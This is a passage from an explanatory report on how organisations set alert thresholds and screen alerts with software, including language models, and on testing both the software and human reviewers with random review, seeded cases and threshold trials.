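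Wisconsin's labels show how many people a moderately accurate system can flag wrongly. About 7,000 of the roughly 65,000 students in each grade received a high-risk label, and nearly 5,000 of those graduated on time. Some may have graduated because the label brought them help, but by the researchers' estimate that would account for only about 350 of them.

The harm to those students is harder to measure. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes former students who objected to the labels. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, said "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the label lowered graduation rates, though their estimate does not rule out a small drop. Graduation rates also do not show whether teachers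 expected less of labelled students, or whether the students noticed.

Needless investigations of families are more intrusive. In Allegheny County, most investigations of reports with mid-range scores led to no case, except where the software fault had made the score too low. Each of those investigations put a family under official suspicion, though some may have been reasonable precautions.

Organisations seldom record such harm in the data they use to improve their software. A client who leaves after an unjustified freeze appears in the records as a closed account. Unless the organisation also logs complaints, reversals and how long each client was restricted, a wrongly frozen account looks no worse in the data than an alert an analyst dismissed in ten minutes.

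### How workload targets distort the record

Targets for the number of alerts that staff close can also make the records less accurate. Suppose a careful review takes 45 minutes, so an analyst can complete about 10 in an eight-hour day. If a manager sets a target of 20 a day, the analyst has 24 minutes for each. If 14 of every 100 alerts are correct, a careful analyst might recognise 12 of them and a hurried one only 7.

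The manager would see output double. The records would also show that only 7 per cent of alerts, rather than 12 per cent, were correct, which would look like a reason to raise the threshold. When the organisation retrained its model, it would count 7 rather than 2 clients with real problems as healthy. The model would then score similar clients lower, so fewer of them would reach a reviewer.

Such a target also adds to analysts' existing incentive to dismiss alerts, because a dismissal and a full investigation each count as one closure. If an analyst needs four hours to prepare a suspicious activity report, one report takes as much time as ten dismissals at the hurried pace. A target for reports filed would instead encourage analysts to report weak cases.

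Targets can also distort a score before it triggers an alert. GitLab's customer success managers supply part of the health score. If a company with a similar system judged its managers by how few of their customers were rated red, the managers would have a reason to record good news and delay bad news. GitLab's advice to use the red rating early counters that temptation only if managers aren't penalized for following it.

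Organisations still need to stop queues from growing. A time limit for starting work on serious alerts, like the two hours Colorado gave its parole officers, does less damage than a quota for closing them, because an officer can meet the time limit without deciding that the alert is false. Reviewers also need to be able to mark an alert as unresolved when they run out of time. Otherwise, a client whom nobody properly checked will appear in the records as one whom staff found to be healthy.

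## Software that screens alerts before a person sees them

Some organisations now pass alerts through a second layer of software before people review them. The simplest kind ranks alerts by how likely they are to be correct. Newer kinds use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read records and write text. An agent is a language model that can also run searches and choose what to look up next.

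Screening systems take over different parts of a reviewer's work. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person, reads what it finds and calculates a risk score. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC in which a conventional model ranks customers and a language model writes a summary for the analyst. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) describes an agent at TikTok Pay that helps staff check new customers against risk lists and asks human experts for guidance.

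Other systems close alerts automatically. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one that was built from analysts' past decisions and is used by the security company Sophos. This approach saves the most time, but a wrongly closed alert may never reach a person.

### How a language model clears a sanctions alert

Banks must check their customers against lists of people under sanctions. Most alerts concern customers who merely have a similar name, and a junior analyst clears them by comparing names and dates of birth. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether language models could do this job. Huyut works for a Turkish bank but used 12,200 invented customers, of whom 1,200 represented people on the British and EU lists. The test had five steps:

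1. A program compares each customer's name with the listed names and raises an alert if the similarity is at least 85 out of 100. This produced 5,823 alerts.
2. The language model receives one alert at a time, with the customer's name, date of birth and nationality, the full list entry, and a 291-word policy.
3. The model classifies the name as the same, a variant or different, and the date of birth as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict.
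4. The model closes or escalates the alert and gives a reason. The policy allows closure only if the date conflicts with every listed date or the name is truly different. A new spelling, or a swapped day and month, is not enough.
5. A customer goes to a senior investigator if the model escalates any of their alerts. An unreadable answer counts as an escalation.

Huyut compared three models with a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted. The rule sent 298 innocent customers to investigators, while the models sent 206, 86 and 7. The models sent fewer because they could often distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one.

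But the models also closed alerts on some listed people. Huyut registered a safety test before the experiment. A model would pass if its miss rate was clearly less than 2 percentage points above the rule's. All three passed, but only because 21 of the invented customers had faulty birth dates that made the rule look worse than it was. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 17 to 24 of 1,097 listed people, and none of the models passed.

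The models made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek's model treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy said not to. Google's Gemma often treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name. Alibaba's Qwen usually assessed both name and date correctly and then closed the alert anyway. Huyut suggests comparing dates with ordinary code, using the model only for names, and automatically checking for decisions that contradict the model's assessment. The experiment did not test this combination.

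Software agents can carry out longer investigations. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation of computer-security alerts among several agents. One directs the process, another chooses the type of investigation, others query logs and user records, and the last combines their findings in a report. The system marks an alert for action if any of the investigations calls for it.

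On recorded investigations from real security teams, CORTEX had a reported false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds. However, the false-positive rate is defined in terms of alerts the system judged harmless, so it may count real problems the system dismissed rather than false alarms. The results table has no separate figure for correct alerts wrongly closed, which an organisation would need before letting such a system close any alerts.

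### When automatic closure is a good trade

In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, the looser threshold produced 575 alerts. Suppose a second layer of software closes 80 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Alerts raised | Closed by software | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| False | 495 | 396 | 99 |
| All | 575 | 400 | 175 |
| Share correct | 14% | 1% | 43% |

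Reviewers' work falls by 70 per cent, and missed cases rise from 20 to 24. This is much better than the stricter threshold, which left reviewers with 149 alerts, only 50 of them correct.

The organisation avoids 396 needless reviews but misses 4 more problems, so it avoids 99 reviews for each additional problem it misses. This is worthwhile if a missed problem does less than 99 times as much harm as a needless review. If reviewers would have recognised only two of the four problems, the limit doubles to 198.

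To judge the trade-off, the organisation has to measure the share of correct alerts that the software closes. Overall accuracy can't replace this measure, because software that closed every alert in the example would be right 86 per cent of the time. Ndichu and colleagues describe the aim as closing as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of correct alerts closed below a fixed limit, typically 2 per cent in working systems. Under that limit, the software could close only one of the 80 correct alerts.

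*REFINE* (2026), which describes another security agent, sets the limit at zero. A system that makes no errors in a test could still exceed that limit. If it wrongly closed none of 80 correct alerts, its true error rate could be almost 4 per cent (the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence).

### Measured results and sellers' claims

Two other studies tested language models on constructed or replayed data. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared language models with conventional name-matching software. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 security alerts generated during a staged attack, 225 of which were related to it. The table includes these results with the others.

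| Study | Data | Live? | Effect on workload | Correct alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turcotte and colleagues | Sophos customers' security alerts | Yes, six months | 61% of alerts closed | 1.36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OCBC customers | Yes, one month | Confirmed share of alerts rose from 61% to 89% | Not measured |
| Huyut | Invented customers, real sanctions lists | No | 31–98% fewer innocent customers escalated than under the rule | 1.6–2.2% (faulty cases excluded) |
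| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | Replayed security logs | No | 8.5–14% of alerts escalated | 40–70% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | The same logs | No | 18.4% of alerts escalated | 3.1% |
| Allen and Hatfield | Constructed pairs of names and addresses | No | 92% fewer false matches than name-matching software | Not applicable (detection rose by 11%) |

Only the first two systems were live, and employees of the companies that run them wrote most or all of both papers. Sophos has the stronger evidence on wrong closures because its analysts checked a sample of alerts that the software would have closed. However, it is unclear what the 1.36 per cent is a share of. In the paper's offline tests, the same term means the share of alerts worth investigating that the software closed. If the live figure instead means the share of closures that were wrong, the software made about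 26,000 mistakes among some 1.9 million closures. The two measures can differ widely, as in the example above, where four errors are 5 per cent of the correct alerts but only 1 per cent of the closed ones.

In all but two cases at Sophos, the incident behind a wrongly closed alert also triggered other alerts that the software handled correctly. Client managers may lack this safety margin, because a family in difficulty might trigger only one alert.

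OCBC's system looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The number of confirmed mules reportedly rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, but the bank did not assign alerts to the old and new systems at random, and analysts may have read the software's reasons before they confirmed a case. The team also estimates that the model misses about one mule in five, but that estimate leaves out mules among customers whom analysts never reviewed.

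The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested often failed because they treated an empty search result as evidence of safety. When searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. A client manager's agent could make the same mistake if nobody had recorded a client's complaints and its search found none. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

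The new design has one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it and a third judge between them, with stronger evidence required to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed far fewer attacks, but the test was easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in this sample, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. A security team would not know that in advance, but the result is weak evidence of how the design would handle attacks that resemble normal activity. The researchers also based the new design on failures they had observed with the same alerts.

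Allen and Hatfield's models were over 10,000 times slower than name-matching software. The researchers therefore propose sending only uncertain pairs to the language model. This cut the running time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Their test covered organisations' names and addresses, so it does not show how well the models would handle the personal names that caused trouble in Huyut's experiment.

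Sellers and consultancies make broader claims. McKinsey says that such tools could reduce manual work in transaction monitoring by up to 50 per cent, and Wei and colleagues note that the security vendors Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise large gains in speed. McKinsey's figure is a best case, and a reduction in manual work does not measure how many alerts the software closes wrongly. The software in the example would reduce reviews by 70 per cent whether 4 or 40 of the 400 alerts it closed were real problems.

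### What a summary leaves out

A reviewer can check a summary's statements against the records, but must open the records to notice that a fact is missing. OCBC's ranking model uses 280 measures of each customer, but the language model that writes the summary receives only the ten that most affected the ranking score. When evaluators rated summaries of 20 confirmed mule cases, the language model the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. A common mistake across the three models tested was to exaggerate how much a measure had contributed to the ranking score, sometimes tenfold.

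The summaries list red flags, reasons and supporting evidence. This format has no obvious place for facts that suggest the customer is innocent, and the evaluation included no innocent customers. OCBC's analysts said the summaries helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before they began a full investigation. An omission is most dangerous at that stage because an analyst who finds the alert implausible may not investigate further.

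An omission can also mislead the next piece of software. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system in which one language model collects evidence, a second summarises it and a third gives a verdict. The third receives only the summary, so evidence the second left out cannot affect the verdict.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose that the model cite its evidence and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. This would reveal some omissions, but a model cannot list a contradicting record it never retrieved. Reviewers also need to compare the model's decision with its reasoning, since the two can conflict, as Qwen's did. US banks largely have to set such safeguards themselves because US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

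### Repeated errors and shared blind spots

Software that learns from analysts' decisions also learns their mistakes. Both security incidents that Sophos's system missed entirely followed alerts that analysts had mislabelled. The system updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes, so one wrong label can quickly affect similar alerts.

Turcotte and colleagues do not train the software on alerts that it closed itself. They also send analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The sample includes every category of alert and gives the software new human decisions to learn from, but it does not include clients who never triggered an alert.

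The second layer cannot recover those clients either. In Huyut's experiment, the name search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, several times as many as any language model did. Most of the people it missed had Arabic names in Turkish spelling, and it missed 31 per cent of all such names.

Huyut then added a second search method, which found 22 more listed people. The simple rule escalated only two more, because it still used the original similarity score to decide whether a name matched. The language models compared the names afresh and escalated 20 to 22 more. A second layer can therefore cancel an improvement in the first if both rely on the same score.

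Overall figures can hide this kind of overlap. Suppose 20 of the 100 clients with a problem have incomplete records, and the first layer flags only 10 of those 20. If the second layer's four wrong closures are all in this group, people will review just 6 of the 20. The system will still send people 76 of the 100 clients, the same number as if the errors were spread evenly.

### Whether software does better than tired reviewers

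Defenders of automatic closure can point out that people also close correct alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report that experts at Sophos accepted the 1.36 per cent error rate because analysts mislabel more alerts as their workload grows. The table applies this argument to the earlier example, in which careful analysts spend 45 minutes per alert and recognise 12 of every 14 real problems, while hurried analysts spend 24 minutes and recognise 7.

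| Arrangement | Alerts reviewed | Hours of review | Problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, careful | 575 | 431 | 69 |
| People only, hurried | 575 | 230 | 40 |
| Software first, then careful people | 175 | 131 | 65 |
| Software first, then hurried people | 175 | 70 | 38 |

The software would help an organisation whose staff are already hurried find 25 more problems in about 100 fewer hours, if staff reviewed the remaining alerts carefully. If the organisation instead cut their hours to 70, it would find slightly fewer problems than before. The benefit depends largely on how the organisation uses the time saved.

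Consistency is also a mixed advantage. Software does not get tired towards the end of a shift, but if it wrongly closes one kind of alert, it will probably do so every time. Analysts' mistakes vary more, so if one analyst misjudges a client, another may notice that client the following month.

None of the studies in the table compared software with people working under a normal load. An organisation could make that comparison by randomly assigning alerts to two groups. People alone would review one group, while software would screen the other and people would review what remained. Both groups would get the same total staff hours. Experts who did not know which group an alert came from would re-examine a random sample, including closed alerts, to estimate how many real problems each group missed. A third group should use a simple rule instead of the language model, because in Huyut's corrected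 results the rule was the only method that reduced the workload without closing an alert on a listed person.

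## How to test the alerts and the people who review them

An organisation cannot tell from reviewers' decisions alone how many problems the software misses or how many correct alerts the reviewers dismiss, so it has to test for both. The table lists six tests, roughly in the order to start them.

| Test | What staff do | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage map | Match every product and client group to the alerts that cover it | Activity that nothing monitors |
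| Below-the-line testing | Review clients just under a threshold | A threshold that is too high |
| Random review | Review unflagged clients chosen by chance | Problems that no rule looks for |
| Seeded cases | Put test cases with known answers in the queue | Reviewers who dismiss real problems |
| Comparison with other routes | Check whether the software flagged problems that came to light in other ways | Kinds of problem the software misses |
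| Threshold trial | Run a new threshold beside the old one | A change that loses more than it saves |

### Mapping what the software covers

A coverage map lists every product, type of transaction and group of clients, with the alerts that apply to each. If a product has no alerts, changing thresholds cannot fill the gap. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority reviewed monitoring at banks in the city, and its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes one bank whose yearly assessment includes products it plans to launch, so it can write new rules before customers start using them.

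A rule can be mapped to a product but receive no data from it. Staff can check for this by comparing the number and value of records in the source system with those that reached the monitoring software. At TD Bank, this comparison would have shown that most transactions never reached the software. Most banks in the Hong Kong review ran such checks regularly, some daily. The HKMA warns banks to take particular care when changing core systems, because a few had failed to account for critical data when doing so.

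Staff also need to know whether each rule works. The HKMA rebuilt the banks' rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those the banks' own systems produced. Most rules worked as intended. But TD Bank's Zelle rules could have passed this test, because the specification itself was faulty. Someone therefore also has to check whether a real client could ever meet the rule's conditions.

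### Below-the-line testing

Below-the-line testing checks whether a threshold is too high. Abrigo's *Optimizing your AML program with above the line below the line testing*, a software vendor's guide, uses the example of a rule that flags wire transfers of $50,000 or more. To test below the line, a bank could lower the threshold to $40,000 on a copy of its data and review a sample of the transfers that the live rule does not flag. To test above the line, it would raise the threshold to $100,000 and check whether the remaining alerts are better and what the bank would miss.

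In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, 426 fell between the stricter and looser thresholds, and 30 of those (7 per cent) had a problem. If staff reviewed 100 of the 426 at random and found 7 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for all 426 would run from about 3 to 14 per cent. If a missed problem does ten times as much harm as a false alert, moving to the looser threshold is worthwhile only if more than 9 per cent of the 426 have a problem. Because the interval extends both below and above 9 per cent, staff couldn't tell from this sample whether the move is worthwhile.

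A badly placed threshold is much easier to detect. At U.S. Bank, about half of the sampled transactions below the threshold led to a report. Even a sample of 20 with 10 reportable transactions would give an interval of 30 to 70 per cent, far above any sensible cutoff.

The test cannot find clients whose scores are low because the software lacks the relevant records. These clients score far below the alert threshold, alongside the healthiest clients.

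### Random review and what a clean sample means

Random review can find those clients because any unflagged client can be selected, but missed cases are rare. At the looser threshold, the software flagged 575 of the 10,000 clients and missed 20 problems among the other 9,425. A random sample of 300 unflagged clients has about a 52 per cent chance of containing none of the 20.

A sample with no problems is therefore weak evidence that all is well. If 1 per cent of unflagged clients had a problem, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time. So at 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One per cent of 9,425 is about 94 clients. The sample therefore can't rule out that the software found 80 problems and missed 94, a sensitivity of 46 per cent, although its true sensitivity is 80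 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they see. If they recognise only 12 of 14, as the careful analysts did in an earlier example, the limit rises to about 109 clients.

A larger sample helps but soon takes a lot of staff time. Staff would have to review about 1,300 unflagged clients for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed cases. At 30 to 45 minutes each, that would take more than twice as long as the first review of all 575 alerts.

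Staff can find more missed cases with 300 reviews by concentrating on the clients most likely to have been missed. Clients just under the threshold already show some signs of a problem. Clients with patchy records also deserve extra attention, because a low score may only reflect missing data. The table divides the 9,425 unflagged clients in this way, with invented numbers of missed cases.

| Group | Clients | Missed cases | Reviewed | Clients that each review represents |
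|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 500 | 8 | 120 | 4.2 |
| Patchy records | 925 | 7 | 120 | 7.7 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 5 | 60 | 133 |

This sample has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one missed case, compared with 48 per cent for a simple random sample of the same size. But it over-represents risky clients, so staff must weight each problem found by the number of clients that one review in its group represents. Suppose they found two problems just under the threshold, where each review represents 4.2 clients, one among clients with patchy records, where each represents 7.7, and none elsewhere. They would estimate 2 × 4.2 + 1 × 7.7, or about 16 missed cases. Without the weights, they would estimate 94 from the same 3 problems in 300 reviews.

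Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) used the same method to study airport X-ray images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*. To get enough images that security staff had missed, they made these a quarter of their sample, at least double the real share, and corrected the results afterwards.

When staff concentrate their reviews on some clients, they learn little about the rest. Finding no problems in 60 random reviews is compatible with up to about 390 missed cases among the other 8,000 clients. If staff did 60 reviews a month for a year and still found nothing, that limit would fall to about 33, provided conditions stayed the same. Random review therefore works better as a small permanent programme than as an occasional audit.

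### Seeded cases: the example of airport security

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used this method for years under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the officer inspecting the images, called a screener, presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether the item was a test. Machines usually add test images to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags.

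*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether screeners' results on projected test images measure anything useful by comparing them with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The data covered almost 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests. A screener whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of catching the real item in a covert test.

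However, the projected images were easier to detect than the real items. Screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the images. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to use the hit rate for the images to compare screeners or track changes, not to estimate how many real threats screeners catch.

Some test images look false. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the ratings implied that 34 per cent had a visual fault or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent for items projected into bags. Reviewers could recognise an invented client file just as easily, for instance if it contained no old correspondence, and they might then learn to spot the tests instead of the problems.

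### How many seeded cases an organisation needs

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded cases has a hit rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent, so a colleague who catches 45 of 50 may be no better.

At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period. More images were needed as screeners' hit rates approached 90 per cent, because easy tests do not separate good screeners from very good ones.

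Few client teams could reach such numbers. If the 575 alerts in the example arrived every month and the organisation added test cases at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, it would use about 17 a month. Each member of a team of five would need about two and a half years to see 100 test cases, but the team together would see 50 in three months. Most organisations should therefore use test cases to assess the team and its working conditions rather than to rank individuals.

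The test should also include innocent cases, because a reviewer can catch every problem by escalating everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which people check work without their usual software. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound items instead of 5 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent, even though their skill is unchanged. Someone who saw only the hit rates could wrongly conclude that their ability had more than doubled.

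Gan and Gan also point out that such tests can reveal automation bias. An organisation could give comparable reviewers the same file with a correct alert, no alert, or a misleading score. If far fewer of them notice the problem when there is no alert, they are taking the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. The same design could show whether judging a file before seeing the score helps, which nobody has tested at Allegheny County's hotline.

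Organisations can test software reviewers in this way too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) seeded errors into drafts based on company accounts and had a language model check them. The model caught about a third of the errors when it looked up one line of the accounts and all of them when it looked up nine. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The experiment involved no people, but it suggests that organisations should avoid telling a software reviewer that the first layer is nearly always right.

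### Whether seeded cases also improve detection

Seeded cases make problems seem less rare, so they might counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only a tenth of the real displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays to 250 real ones and told students afterwards where the target was, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

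The benefit depended on how closely the tests resembled the real targets. When students looked for both a T and an O, they improved mostly on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. A bank that tested its analysts only with suspicious cash deposits might make them better at noticing those deposits but no better at noticing suspicious transfers. The tests also made up a sixth of all displays, a much larger share than at airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that did not, but other differences between the airports could have contributed.

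Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result. They compared two protocols that required the same amount of work. In one, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used for test images that always contained a target. The tests raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people then caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, much as they would with a lower threshold. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists, and only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment. The study also lacked a comparison with a single reader who had no test images.

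The case for seeded cases as a measurement is therefore stronger than the case for them as a way to improve detection.

### The cost and ethics of false clients

A fake gun projected onto a bag's X-ray image delays the bag by seconds, but an invented client can take 45 minutes to review. Fifty of them would use almost 38 hours of staff time. On a child-abuse hotline, that could delay help for a real child. Hotline staff should therefore review test cases in separate sessions, even though they may be more careful when they know that every case is a test.

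In a live queue, the organisation must intercept a test case before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, a caseworker might search for a family that doesn't exist, or a bank might file a report on an invented customer. Revealing the answer as soon as the reviewer decides prevents this and gives the reviewer feedback. The organisation must also remove test cases from its statistics and from the data it uses to train software.

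Old cases with known outcomes are more realistic than invented ones, but they contain real people's private information. Staff should remove identifying details and check that each file shows only what a reviewer could have known at the time.

Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains tests. The screeners in the airport study knew, and so did Chen and Howe's participants. Secret tests would probably damage trust in managers, especially if the results led to punishment. The evidence for seeded cases comes from airports and laboratories, so these recommendations about client work rest on judgement.

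An organisation can also copy the covert tests. A bank employee could open an account and move money in a pattern that should trigger an alert. This tests the data feed, the rule, the threshold and the reviewer together, whereas a seeded case in the queue tests only the reviewer.

### Comparing alerts with problems found by other routes

Some clients' problems come to light through complaints, staff referrals or police enquiries rather than through the software. Staff can check how many of these clients the software had already flagged. If it had flagged 20 out of 25, its estimated sensitivity would be 80 per cent, with an interval of about 61 to 91 per cent. This check takes far less work than reviewing 1,300 unflagged clients.

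The estimate is too high if both routes pick up the same obvious problems and miss the subtle ones. It is too low if staff refer only clients who have no alert, because they assume somebody is already dealing with the rest. An organisation should therefore read the 25 cases as well as count them. If the five that the software missed all involve the same product, that is enough to justify a closer look at the product.

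A software supplier can find the cases its alerts missed more easily than a bank can, because the supplier eventually hears of every cancellation, while a bank may never learn about a launderer nobody noticed.

### Trying a new threshold before adopting it

The safest way to try a new threshold is to have the software record which clients it would flag while staff continue to work from the old one. Staff then review a sample of the clients flagged by only one of the two thresholds.

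Raising a threshold is easier to test than lowering it, because the organisation has already reviewed the alerts it would lose. In the example, the organisation should be able to use its past decisions to find most of the 30 correct alerts that the stricter threshold would remove, though not those that reviewers wrongly dismissed. An organisation lowering the threshold has no past decisions on the alerts it would add, so it must review new cases.

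A silent trial doesn't show how extra alerts would affect the staff's work. First reviews of the 426 extra alerts at the looser threshold would take 213 to 320 hours, and staff might find that time by hurrying or by calling fewer unflagged clients. A live trial would capture these effects if it used the looser threshold for a random half of the clients and the stricter one for the rest. With 5,000 clients in each half, the looser threshold would flag about 40 problems and the stricter one 25. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial would have to run for several months. It should count all problems that come to light, whether or not an alert flagged them.

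Firms need to retest thresholds as clients and products change. The banks in the Hong Kong review generally reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after alerts surged or a new product launched. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls for tests before and after a system goes live.

### Which measures of reviewers mislead

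Organisations often track how many alerts reviewers override, how long they take and how often they agree. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether the decisions are right.

In the table, two teams each receive the 575 alerts from the looser threshold, of which 80 are correct. Each team dismisses 400, Team A after reading the files and Team B at random. In the last row, a team gains one point for each false alert it dismisses and loses ten for each correct alert it dismisses, so acting on every alert would score zero.

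| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 70% | 70% |
| False alerts dismissed | 396 | 344 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 4 | 56 |
| Net benefit of the review | 356 | −216 |

Team B does more harm than good, but its override rate is the same. The rate is useful mainly as a warning when it changes suddenly, or when it is so close to zero that reviewers may be approving everything.

Review time has similar limits as a measure of how carefully someone checked an alert. It can identify reviewers who cannot have read the files because they closed the alerts in ten seconds, but it can't confirm that an hour-long review was thorough, since the reviewer may have spent that hour on irrelevant records.

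An organisation can check whether its standards are clear by having two reviewers assess the same alerts independently and measuring how often they agree. But reviewers who dismiss most alerts will often agree by chance. If each dismisses 86 per cent at random, they agree on about 76 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. An observed agreement of 90 per cent then becomes (90 − 76) / (100 − 76), or about 0.58. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since both can miss the same problem. Chen and Howe cite research on visual search in which, when one person missed a target, the other often missed it too.

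Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they catch problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised software that writes code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

The most informative measure is how often reviewers change the outcome for the better, minus how often they change it for the worse. Experts can estimate this by re-examining a random sample of alerts without knowing the original decisions. Among 100 dismissed alerts, they would find about 1 wrong dismissal by Team A and 14 by Team B. Re-examining 100 alerts would take about 75 hours, at 45 minutes each. A full assessment would also sample the alerts that reviewers upheld.

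Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes a similar standard in the Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He wants banks to collect evidence on where human checks catch serious problems, change the outcome or merely add delay. He also accepts that a check may still be needed for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

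The performance figures that HKMA describes at banks are mostly narrower, such as the number of alerts, the share that are false and the share that lead to a report. A bank could improve both shares by raising its alert thresholds, but it would then miss more crime. One bank also tracks the share of alerts that its software wrongly closes, which gives it some protection against this.

Tests of reviewers' actual performance are expensive and need expert staff, and results from one setting may not apply in another. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists, which might ask whether reviewers know that they tend to trust software too much. A checklist is quick, but the students whom Skitka told about automation bias still made as many omission errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining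 the two, with tests where a checklist leaves doubt. An organisation with few staff could start with the sample of dismissed alerts, which requires no invented cases.

### Working conditions that oversight needs

Reviewers can act on what these tests find only if they have time, information and authority. Tests of working conditions are scarce, and most of the evidence concerns workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload caught fewer projected threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster during the shift. It also reports that breaks generally improve performance on tasks that need sustained attention. Reading a client's file is slower and more varied than watching X-ray images, so the ten-minute figure probably doesn't apply to client reviews. An organisation can find its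 own limit by comparing results on seeded cases early and late in a shift.

**Protected time and a limit on the queue.** These two safeguards depend on each other. The manager in the earlier time budget had 100 clients and 80 hours a month, and spent two hours on each alert and one on each unprompted call. For every unflagged client to get a call at least once every T months, the number of alerts A must satisfy

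2 × A + (100 − A) / T ≤ 80

The manager can handle at most 34 alerts a month with a call every six months, or 28 with a call every three months. If more arrive, the organisation can add staff, raise the threshold after a trial, or accept less contact. It should record the extra alerts as unreviewed and sample them to see what it is missing, rather than let them disappear as U.S. Bank did with its caps.

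None of the studies described here tested protected contact time in client management. The argument for it rests on arithmetic and on the experiments about what people miss when software gives no alert. Other industries set minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan note that American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licence active. Unprompted calls could similarly help staff keep their ability to notice problems without an alert, but this is also unproven.

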